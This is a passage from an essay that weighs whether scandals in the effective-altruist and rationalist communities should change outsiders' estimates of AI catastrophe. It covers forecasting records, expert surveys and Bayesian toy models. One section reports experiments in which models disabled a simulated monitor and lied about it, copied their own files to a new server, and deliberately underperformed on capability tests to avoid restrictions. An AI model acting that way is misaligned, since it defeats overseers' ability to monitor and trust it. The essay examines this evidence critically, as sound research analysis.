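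One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but it favours people who gave a higher one. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance that AI would help solve such a problem by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. Many of the doubters had reasoned that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others had expected the rule requiring two years between a solution and a prize to delay the result, but that rule concerns the wording of the question more than the ability of AI. Past frequency is a good guide until something new starts to cause the event, so people who dismiss an AI catastrophe because nothing like it has happened could be making the same mistake.

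Some surprises were smaller than they looked. In a survey late in 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and four earlier models had solved three between them, so five years of expected progress amounted to two more problems.

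Two prominent members of the communities also made forecasts in early 2022 about whether AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025. Paul Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky's estimate was closer to the outcome than those of Christiano, the tournament's experts or its superforecasters, although he too thought gold unlikely. A fair record would include this forecast alongside his early ones about nanotechnology, which still count against him. A reader of the tournament results also noticed that several forecasters with outstanding records in Alexander's annual contest, among them the group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was only a handful of cases and that ties to the communities might explain it.

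Cowen has a good record here too. In 2025 he expected AI to match the best human forecasters within one or two years, while the statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error overlap, but Cowen was clearly closer than Silver.

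### From progress to catastrophe

Cowen expected rapid progress but distrusted the communities' predictions of disaster. These views are compatible because, to kill everyone, an AI would have to be very capable, act against human interests and overcome people's attempts to stop it. A score on the MATH benchmark has no bearing on whether an AI would act against human interests or overcome those attempts. The break-outs of 2026 are more relevant, though they fell far short of extinction.

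Progress in AI matters for people whose low estimates depended on AI being slow to arrive. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance that extremely powerful AI would exist by 2100, and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. Her estimate of extinction was then 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If events persuade her that powerful AI is 90% likely, her estimate should rise to 3.6%, slightly above the AI experts' median. But if she had already assumed that powerful AI would arrive, and thought people would almost certainly keep it under control, the last four years of test scores give her little reason to change her mind.

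The tournament had few short-run questions on which the most and least worried participants disagreed. The two camps gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 short-run questions, so the results could do little to show which camp forecasts better. Some questions due to resolve in 2030 are better for this, such as whether Nick Bostrom will say that human-level AI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

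Human survival until 2030 will hardly count as evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is better. If the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, about 0.3% falls before 2030. The same calculation gives about 0.04% for the superforecasters. Survival is very likely on both estimates, so it would change the odds between them by less than a third of one per cent. Forecasts of extinction therefore have almost no track record that could make the scandals irrelevant to judging their reliability, and the scandals keep whatever small weight they have because failure in one matter predicts failure in another.

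## How much of the case for AI risk rests on the communities' word

Forecasts of extinction have almost no track record, so an outsider can't use past accuracy to decide how far to trust the communities. But she may not need to trust them much. The scandals should lower her credence in an AI catastrophe only to the extent that it rests on the communities' word. People with no ties to the communities have also given estimates, and she can read direct evidence, such as tests of AI systems, for herself.

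### What members say

Estimates from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports that, among 44 people in the field who answered a survey in 2021, staff at Yudkowsky's institute gave much higher figures than the rest. A year later the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over and cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, according to the longtermism newsletter Future Matters.

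Lists of well-known people's estimates also circulate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Karnofsky at 50% and Christiano at 46%. Such lists mix answers to different questions. Christiano's 46%, from 2023, was his probability that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

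In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk work estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, so their figures for AI alone should be somewhat lower. People who thought the danger negligible would also have had little reason to attend.

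### What AI researchers say

The largest survey to ask AI researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, out of about 20,000 contacted. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of the respondents how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures.

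A second version of the question asked only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The researchers who answered it gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the first version, even though extinction from that one cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The two groups were random samples of the same people, so the wording must have made much of the difference. An outsider can conclude that many researchers think the chance is well above zero, but it shouldn't matter much to her whether the median is 5% or 10%.

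The survey has many critics. None of the six venues it recruited from specialises in ethics, and in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, named others she thought should have been included. She had ignored her invitation and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers say that the invitation didn't mention risk, that they paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

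*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because it treats them as forecasters and hides how unsure they are.

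The two results are consistent, since a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about harms she expects next year. But someone who really believed there was a one in twenty chance that everyone dies would probably worry about that most. Many people who answered 5% may have meant something like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a discussion of the subject, an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers, with a mean of 50.5%.

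| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of work on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Late 2025 or early 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 40–60% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
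| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

### Prominent scientists and company leaders

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI, but their estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. An outsider who wants to rely on the field's founders therefore has to choose among them.

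Hinton's risk estimate varies from list to list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50%. He explained the difference in 2024, saying that his own impression was above 50% but that he gave 10–20% to allow for people who thought the risk was lower. His public number therefore partly reflects deference to others, which in his case lowered it.

Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% was for AI turning out "catastrophic", which needn't mean extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence but gave no number. All three statements appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper from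 Yudkowsky's institute that argues for halting the race to build superintelligence. The people quoted are outside the institute, but its staff chose the quotations.

Some insiders' figures rose sharply in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. It also reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%, with no date attached, and that the OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, so his figure belongs with the communities' own.

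Words like "catastrophe" are also hard to interpret in larger polls. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophic outcomes within five years. But a loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic. A bad software failure could cost that much, so the result is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

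The most authoritative outside assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives no probability for loss of control. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" and that some experts consider it implausible. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems showed early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would make it possible. That judgement predates the summer's break-outs, and AI agents have become considerably more capable since. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated the judgement but cited the February report for it, so the two documents amount to one assessment.

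### What anyone can inspect

Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require an AI system to have abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and enough access to do harm. Experiments so far mostly concern the first two conditions.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the skills an AI would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other skills were mixed. Newer models have long since replaced both, so their failures offer little reassurance about current models.

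Other experiments tested what models tend to do. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it when questioned, and one copied what it had been told were its own files to a new server. Models have also scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that high scores would bring restrictions. When researchers tested OpenAI's o3, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment, and raised the question of whether to sabotage its own performance in order to be released.

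These results show that models can undermine oversight when the situation rewards it, a claim sceptics could once dismiss as speculation. They don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use. Telling a model to succeed at all costs encourages it to break rules, and a model that disables a pretend monitor may be acting out the scenario it was given.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 such studies by whether they measured what they claimed to, covered all of it, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. None did well on the last criterion. They concluded that the studies make loss of control "weakly plausible", and stressed that this phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They added that good evidence about the most dangerous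 abilities may be impossible to get, since no responsible researcher would let a model try them for real.

Parts of their verdict are already out of date. They covered models released up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence leaned slightly against the idea that models understand their own situation. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. This makes reassuring test results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

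The break-outs of summer 2026 are better evidence than any of the 19 studies in one respect, because they affected real systems. Nobody has to rely on the communities to know what happened. But neither the break-outs nor any test has settled whether AI systems' abilities will keep growing, whether developers can train the tendency out of them, or whether people will notice and respond in time. Someone who answers those questions from one of the communities' essays without checking it is relying on the communities again, even if everything she says about the tests is true.

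### Where outsiders got their views

Outsiders' agreement adds less evidence if they got their opinions from the communities. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the extreme case. Kauk put the survey's question to 241 AI models, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. However, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo published estimates. The models' agreement may therefore add almost no evidence beyond the polls in their training data.

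Human experts can copy each other too, but several facts suggest that AI researchers didn't simply copy the communities. More than half of the researchers Grace and colleagues asked thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, so they weren't deferring to the people who worry. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia, where the communities presumably have less reach, gave higher medians than the rest.

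The median also stayed the same while the communities' reputation fell. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the organisers asked how likely human-level AI was to have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% each time. FTX collapsed between the last two surveys. The mean fell from 14% to 9% over the same period, but nobody asked respondents why, and the 2023 respondents came from more conferences.

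An answer from people who have barely thought about the subject is worth counting separately if they didn't get it from the communities, but it probably isn't based on much research. It may be what a cautious person says when a stranger asks about an unfamiliar disaster.

The survey has financial and personal ties to the communities. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and its acknowledgements include MacAskill, Beckstead, Cotra, Carlsmith and Tallinn. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please anyone because such work was easy to fund, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample more representative. That seems a good answer to a charge of rigging, but the funders are more likely to have influenced the choice of question. A survey that asks thousands of people for the probability of extinction will produce headlines about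 extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues let people name their own worry and got very different results.

Some of the scientists are more independent of the communities than others. Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his mind after working on language models and realising how easily copies of a digital system can share what each has learned. That is a technical reason, and he was well placed to judge it. Bengio dates his alarm to the months after ChatGPT appeared. His research group, LawZero, has since accepted money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but he gave his 20% estimate two years before LawZero opened. The scientists' basic worry is also older than the communities. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had all warned by the 1960s that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

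The official bodies draw both on people with ties to the communities and on critics of their views about AI risk. Staff from Forethought, where MacAskill works, helped write the International AI Safety Report, as did staff from Apollo Research, which ran some of the experiments the report describes and has received money from Open Philanthropy. So did Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a normal technology, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, had worked at a research centre that grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But the UK institute also employs Summerfield and colleagues, who accused researchers studying AI scheming of groupthink. If the communities controlled these bodies, they would probably have kept such critics out.

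Experiments require less trust than opinions if other people can repeat them. A sceptic can run the monitoring test on any publicly available model and see whether it disables the monitor, but she can't do this with unreleased models or check a company's internal records of a break-out. People also check less of the evidence than they could, as Navaie's pilot found no independent replications cited in ten alignment papers.

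### Learning an argument and believing a number

Many outsiders and most members first heard the case for AI risk through the communities, but that doesn't mean they believe it on the communities' authority. A student who learned a theorem from a teacher later jailed for fraud has no reason to doubt it if she followed every step of the proof, but she has reason to look it up if she only copied down the result.

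Readers can check many steps in the arguments about AI for themselves, though the arguments aren't proofs. One step is that a system trained to score well will sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task. Anyone can look for examples, and Bengio and colleagues describe several. Grace and colleagues showed researchers a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI gives you what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Of those who read it, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They were judging the argument itself, and Russell's reputation played little part. Most didn't think the problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems, so their views fell well short of the communities' conclusions.

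A reader can't check a bare number the way she can check an argument. A listener who adopts someone's figure of 46% without asking what it covers or how they arrived at it is relying entirely on their judgement. A reader can partly check a six-step estimate such as Carlsmith's, because she can inspect the steps, though she may be taking the probability of each on trust.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first circulated in 2025, estimates how much of the dispute over AI risk is open to inspection. The study used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technologists, and sorted their premises into five types: definitions, claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. It then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and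 looked for the disagreements that produced the others.

| What the underlying disagreement was about | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Current facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by a bad one. An outsider can look for evidence on both questions without knowing anything about either man's social circle.

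Disagreements about causes and current facts make up about 59% of the total, and people can investigate these now. Forecasts are harder to check because the outcomes aren't known yet, but people can usually give reasons for them. Koçak and colleagues note that a project in which opposing experts argued for months also traced their disagreement more to causes and forecasts than to morals. The project produced little agreement, so people may not change their minds even when they can inspect a claim.

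The study has several limits. Language models did the sorting, although human reviewers who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196. More seriously, the method can't detect deference. If a guest believed a claim because Yudkowsky had made it, the claim would still appear in the data as an ordinary premise. Podcast guests have arguments to offer, so they probably defer less than their listeners do. Finally, the two sides disagree most about causes, and the speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual claims. Listeners have to supply these missing steps themselves, which are the ones people are most likely to have accepted without noticing.

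### Who has most to lose

If the communities were discredited, the people with the most reason to revise their views would be those who hold a high estimate because specialists do. Suppose a civil servant puts the risk at 25% because specialists in existential risk tend to give that figure. She has no argument of her own, and most of those specialists are members of the communities. If she stopped trusting them entirely, she could still rely on AI researchers' 5%, or on Hinton and Bengio, so her estimate wouldn't have to fall to zero. But most of the difference between 5% and 25% would be in doubt.

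The scandals give someone who puts AI risk at 5% because AI researchers do much less reason to revise her estimate than someone who relies on the communities' word. Her figure is uncertain for reasons unrelated to FTX, such as the wording of the question. An engineer who worked through the evidence herself also has little reason to revise her estimate, even if it is 25%.

Neither the median researcher nor the International AI Safety Report supports near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, and Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are far lower. A person who is 95% sure has either worked through Yudkowsky's argument and found every step close to certain, or taken his word for it. If she took his word for it, evidence that the communities are unreliable weakens her estimate more than anyone else's.

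## How much credence to give up

Supporters of the argument from scandal conclude that credence in an AI catastrophe should fall, but they seldom say by how much. One can calculate the drop with Bayes' rule by assuming a few probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative rather than measured, and were chosen partly to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The basic calculation

Suppose an outsider thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening before she hears from the communities. She is 80% confident that they judge AI reliably, meaning there is a 60% chance they would warn of a catastrophe if the danger were real and a 10% chance if it weren't. If they are unreliable, she thinks there is a 50% chance they would warn of one either way.

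In 1,000 cases that match her beliefs, the danger is real in 50 and the community is reliable in 800, and neither fact makes the other more likely.

| Community | Danger | Cases | Cases with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Real | 40 | 24 |
| Reliable | Not real | 760 | 76 |
| Unreliable | Real | 10 | 5 |
| Unreliable | Not real | 190 | 95 |

The communities did warn, which leaves 200 cases. The danger is real in 29 of them, so her credence rises from 5% to 14.5%.

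Then she learns of the scandals. Suppose they are twice as likely in an unreliable community as in a reliable one, occurring in every unreliable community and half the reliable ones. Of the original 1,000 cases, 400 reliable and 200 unreliable remain, so her trust, leaving the warning aside, drops from 80% to 67%. Among the cases with a warning, the danger is now real in 12 + 5 = 17 and unreal in 38 + 95 = 133. Her credence in the danger is therefore 17 out of 150, or 11.3%.

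If the scandals are five times as likely in an unreliable community, only a fifth of the reliable cases remain. Her trust falls to 160 out of 360, or 44%, and her credence falls to 9.8 out of 120, or 8.2%. If she loses all trust, only the unreliable cases are left. The danger is real in 5 of the 100 that contain a warning, so her credence returns to 5%.

The same results follow from a formula. If her trust is t, the warning multiplies her odds by

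(0.6t + 0.5(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.5(1 − t)).

That is about 3.2 when t is 0.8, about 2.4 when t is 0.67, about 1.7 when t is 0.44, and exactly 1 when t is 0.

When t is 1 the ratio is 6, which would put her at 24%. So a woman who had taken the communities' word without question should lower her estimate by 9.5 points for admitting a one in five chance that they are unreliable, and by only 3.2 more for scandals that are twice as likely in an unreliable community as in a reliable one. If she had never considered that they might be unreliable, she should have made most of this correction before FTX collapsed.

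### The warning also changes trust

Half of the 200 warnings in the table come from unreliable communities, so hearing the warning lowers the outsider's trust from 80% to 50% before she knows of any scandal. Her trust falls because a catastrophe seemed unlikely to her and reliable people seldom announce unlikely things. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models in which belief and trust change together like this. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested one of these models on people and found support for it.

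A reader can easily count the same doubt twice. Someone may put her trust in the communities at 50% because their warning that machines could kill everyone sounds far-fetched. That 50% already takes the warning into account. If she puts it into the formula as though it didn't, she gets 8.8% instead of the correct 14.5%.

### How damning a scandal can be

The ratios of two and five concern reliability about AI, but the scandals were mostly about other things. Suppose again that the link between the two is weak, so that 60% of groups that judge AI badly also judge their own affairs badly, compared with 40% of other groups. With the ratio of 3 guessed earlier, the leaders' praise for Bankman-Fried is only about 1.2 times as likely from a group that judges AI badly as from one that doesn't ((0.6 × 3 + 0.4) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6) ≈ 1.2). That lowers the outsider's credence from 14.5% to roughly 13.5%.

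On these assumptions, no scandal could do much more. Even conclusive proof that the leaders misjudge their own affairs would have a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and leave her at 12.6%. To justify a ratio of five, a critic has to hold that groups bad at judging AI are at least five times as likely as others to mismanage themselves. Rao might accept something like that, but the research on how far faults carry over gives little support for so strong a link, and even a ratio of two is generous to the critics.

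### More scandals from the same cause

New stories about the communities keep appearing, but each one justifies lowering the estimate a little further only if it gives an outsider information the others didn't.

Suppose the scandals all come from one habit, such as trusting a rich ally too readily, which exists in 80% of unreliable communities and 40% of reliable ones. Each scandal has a probability of 0.9 where the habit exists and 0.1 where it doesn't. The first scandal then has a probability of 0.74 in an unreliable community and 0.42 in a reliable one, a ratio of about 1.8, which lowers the outsider's credence from 14.5% to 11.9%. After five such scandals, the combined ratio is 2.0 and her credence is 11.3%. The ratio can't go above 2, because the scandals are evidence only that the habit exists, and the habit is twice as common in unreliable communities.

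If she treated the five as independent, she would multiply 1.8 by itself five times, get about 17, and end at 6.1%. Doing the same with the guessed ratios for the six main cases would take her to 5.5%, almost as low as if she had no trust at all.

A reader should ask how surprising each new scandal would be to someone who already knew about the others. Another account of the movement's leaders praising Bankman-Fried would hardly surprise anyone by now. The OpenAI directors' failure to foresee how staff would react to Altman's dismissal is more informative, because it involved different people and a different mistake.

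### Evidence from elsewhere

The outsider may also have evidence that is independent of the communities, such as reports of the summer's break-outs or the opinions of researchers who reached their own conclusions. Suppose this evidence is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

| Scandals' likelihood in an unreliable community, compared with a reliable one | Trust, leaving the warning aside | Credence from the warning alone | Credence with the other evidence as well |
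|---|---|---|---|
| No scandals | 80% | 14.5% | 33.7% |
| Twice as likely | 67% | 11.3% | 27.7% |
| Five times as likely | 44% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| No trust left | 0% | 5% | 13.6% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure before it converted to odds, multiplied by three, and converted back to a percentage. For example, 14.5% is odds of 29 to 171, which become 87 to 171, or 33.7%. With no trust left, the odds are 3 to 19, so her credence can't fall below 13.6% however badly the communities behave.

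Her credence falls by more percentage points in the last column than in the one before, even though she is better informed there. The scandals multiply her odds by the same factor in both columns, and that factor moves a probability further when it starts nearer the middle. Independent evidence raises the lowest level her credence can fall to, but it doesn't make the warning matter less. That happens only for someone who, like the engineer, already has the information behind the warning.

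The floor holds only if the other evidence is independent of the effective-altruist and rationalist communities. If it reached her through them, the scandals weaken it too, and the floor is closer to 5%.

### Discredited testimony is not evidence for the opposite

The communities' disgrace isn't a reason to think AI is safe, though critics sometimes write as if it were. Courts have a rule against the same mistake. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), a magazine's review of a loudspeaker had said that the instruments seemed to wander "about the room", and the reviewer testified that by "about" he had meant something closer to "across". The trial judge didn't believe him and concluded that he must have known the sentence was false when he wrote it. The U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge who disbelieves a witness "may simply disregard" the testimony, but that disbelief isn't normally enough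 to establish the contrary.

Rationalists have a maxim, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky illustrated with flying saucers. The fact that many foolish people believe in them is no evidence against aliens, unless aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. In *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011), Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky had put this too strongly. He imagined two respected Mormon archaeologists who publish equally odd claims. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, as Mormons traditionally believe, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. Alexander would look harder at the second claim, because nobody has a religious reason to believe it. If he learned that many Mormons did have such a reason, he would lose interest in that claim too. Learning why people make a claim can therefore lower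 its probability, but only to where it stood before they made it.

If the outsider gave the community's warnings no weight, her estimate would be 5%. As with the mechanic, she could go lower only if the source tended to get things backwards. Suppose an unreliable community would warn with probability 0.4 when the danger was real and 0.6 when it wasn't. Concluding that the community was unreliable would then take her to 3.4%. This is possible in principle. Merdes and colleagues discuss a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source can be anti-reliable, like a thermometer with its ends swapped. But such a source still has to respond to the facts in order to get them backwards. People who are careless, vain or too fond of a donor make less systematic errors.

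A reader of Alexander's post suggested a better reason to lower an estimate below its starting point. If many people badly want to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. The communities have spent two decades and a great deal of money looking for signs that AI is dangerous, so finding little would be evidence against the danger. Whether they have found little depends on what the experiments and incidents show, not on how members of the communities treated one another.

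People can also give up too little credence. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), information often keeps influencing people's judgements after it is retracted. Someone who has decided to ignore the communities may still feel that 15% is about right, because she has known the figure for years.

### When less trust means more worry

I have assumed so far that an unreliable community warns at random. It might instead understate danger, because its members fear looking foolish or have friends and shares in AI companies. If it warns with probability 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.02 when it isn't, then in the 1,000 cases it warns in 3 of its 10 dangerous ones and 3.8 of its 190 safe ones. In total, 27 of the 106.8 warnings are true, so the outsider's credence after a warning is 25.3%.

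When she learns of scandals that are twice as likely in an unreliable community as in a reliable one, half the reliable cases drop out, as before. Her credence becomes 15 out of 56.8, or 26.4%. If the scandals are five times as likely, it rises to 29.1%. Losing trust in the community now raises her estimate instead of lowering it, because an unreliable community here hardly ever gives warnings, and a warning from it is 15 times as likely if the danger is real, compared with 6 times for a reliable community.

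Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, treat bias in much this way. They separate a source's expertise from the strength and direction of its bias, and in their model a claim is more persuasive when it runs against the source's bias. In the extreme case, an unreliable community would be so biased toward reassurance that it never warned, so a warning would tell the outsider that this community was reliable. Her credence would then be 24%, and no scandal could change it.

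The variant fits an AI company's employees better than people who have been predicting doom on the internet since 2008.

An outsider who can't tell which kind of fault the scandals reveal should become less sure of her estimate of AI risk. Before the scandals, her estimate was 14.5% or 25.3%, depending on how she assumed the community was unreliable. If scandals are five times as likely in an unreliable community as in a reliable one, those estimates become 8.2% and 29.1%, which are much further apart.

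Doubt sometimes widens the range around an estimate without changing the estimate itself. Suppose someone has no opinion about AI and has adopted the communities' figure of 10%, thinking that their odds could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Her range is about 5% to 18%. After the scandals she thinks the odds could be off by a factor of five, so her range becomes about 2% to 36%. Her central estimate is still 10%, because she has learned that the communities' estimates are less precise than she thought, but not that they are too high. The outsider's estimate fell because she had a lower figure of her own to return to.

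### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows the probability that an unreliable community would warn of an AI catastrophe, so the 11.3%, which is calculated from guesses at this and similar probabilities, is less exact than it looks. The table shows how the result changes when one guess changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Before the scandals | Scandals twice as likely | Scandals five times as likely |
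|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| A reliable community never makes a mistake | 32.1% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| An unreliable community warns nine times in ten, whatever the facts | 11.8% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| An unreliable community understates danger | 25.3% | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| She starts at 1% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| She starts at 30% | 58.0% | 51.0% | 42.0% |

The starting credence matters most. Two people who agree about everything else, including how bad the scandals are, can end up with credences of 1.7% and 42%. A critic who thinks AI catastrophe is absurd and a member of these circles who thinks it likely may therefore argue about Bankman-Fried when their real disagreement is about how dangerous AI is.

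The starting point is also the guess that people are least able to make honestly. Many people got all their opinions about AI catastrophe, directly or indirectly, from these communities, so they can't easily say what they would have thought otherwise.

Trust is hard to estimate too. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) describes two ways of judging a source one has never met. The first is to assume that it is moderately reliable, for instance right 66% of the time. A warning from such a source would raise the outsider's estimate of the risk from 5% to 9.3%. The second is to judge the source by how plausible its claims are, but then people's trust mostly reflects the opinions they already held. If two people both begin with 80% trust, and one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 50%, the warning lowers the first person's trust to 46% and the second's to 74%. Each has learned only that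 the communities said something she found more or less believable. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they studied solves this problem.

So the model's exact figures should not be taken seriously, and its safest use is to find out what a position commits someone to. Dorst defends toy models in philosophy on similar grounds, because building a model sometimes shows that seemingly compatible principles contradict each other.

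Someone who thinks the scandals should cut her estimate from 14.5% to 8% or less must be relying almost entirely on the communities' word and assuming a strong link between how people run a movement and how they judge AI. If she thinks the link is weak, she should lower her estimate by about one percentage point. Someone who has worked through the evidence herself, or whose worry rests on what AI systems have done, can leave her estimate roughly unchanged. If the scandals show that effective altruism goes easy on its funders, that should add to the alarm of Williams, who complains that the movement is too close to the AI industry to stop it.

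In this model, a community's warning can't justify near-certainty. Moving from 5% to 95% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361, but a warning from a fully trusted community has a ratio of 6. Anyone who reached 95% on the communities' word was overconfident even before accounting for the scandals.

### Investigating instead of revising

Doubt about where a belief came from can be a reason to check the belief even when the doubt is too weak to justify giving the belief up. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) gives the example of Jane, a historian who concludes after two months in a library that Catherine the Great sang Homer in the bath. She then hears that somebody has replaced historical documents with forgeries in one of the city's 800 or more libraries. The chance that it was her library is about one in 800, so she shouldn't abandon her conclusion,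 but she has a good reason to telephone the library and ask. If she learns that forgeries had replaced more than 90% of its historical documents before she began, she should give the conclusion up.

Yarandi calls the intermediate cases gray. In another, the daughter of a prominent communist finds documents showing that the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague, and a friend suggests that her upbringing made her too ready to believe them. She could settle the worry by finding out how far her upbringing affects her judgement, looking for more evidence about the plague, or showing the documents to people with a different background to see whether they agree. Yarandi thinks she has a reason to do these things but no duty to, and that Jane could decline to telephone because she had lost interest in the subject.

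Most members of the communities are probably in a gray case. The scandals make it somewhat more likely that they judge AI badly, but far from 90% likely. Still, Yarandi's contrast between revising and investigating is sharper for people who either hold a belief or don't than for people who hold it to some degree. The outsider can lower her credence from 14.5% to 13.5% and then investigate. She may lose interest in the question if it is only a hobby, but a civil servant who relies on a specialist's 25% estimate to write AI regulations has a job that requires her to check. Yarandi allows that a person's role can create such expectations.

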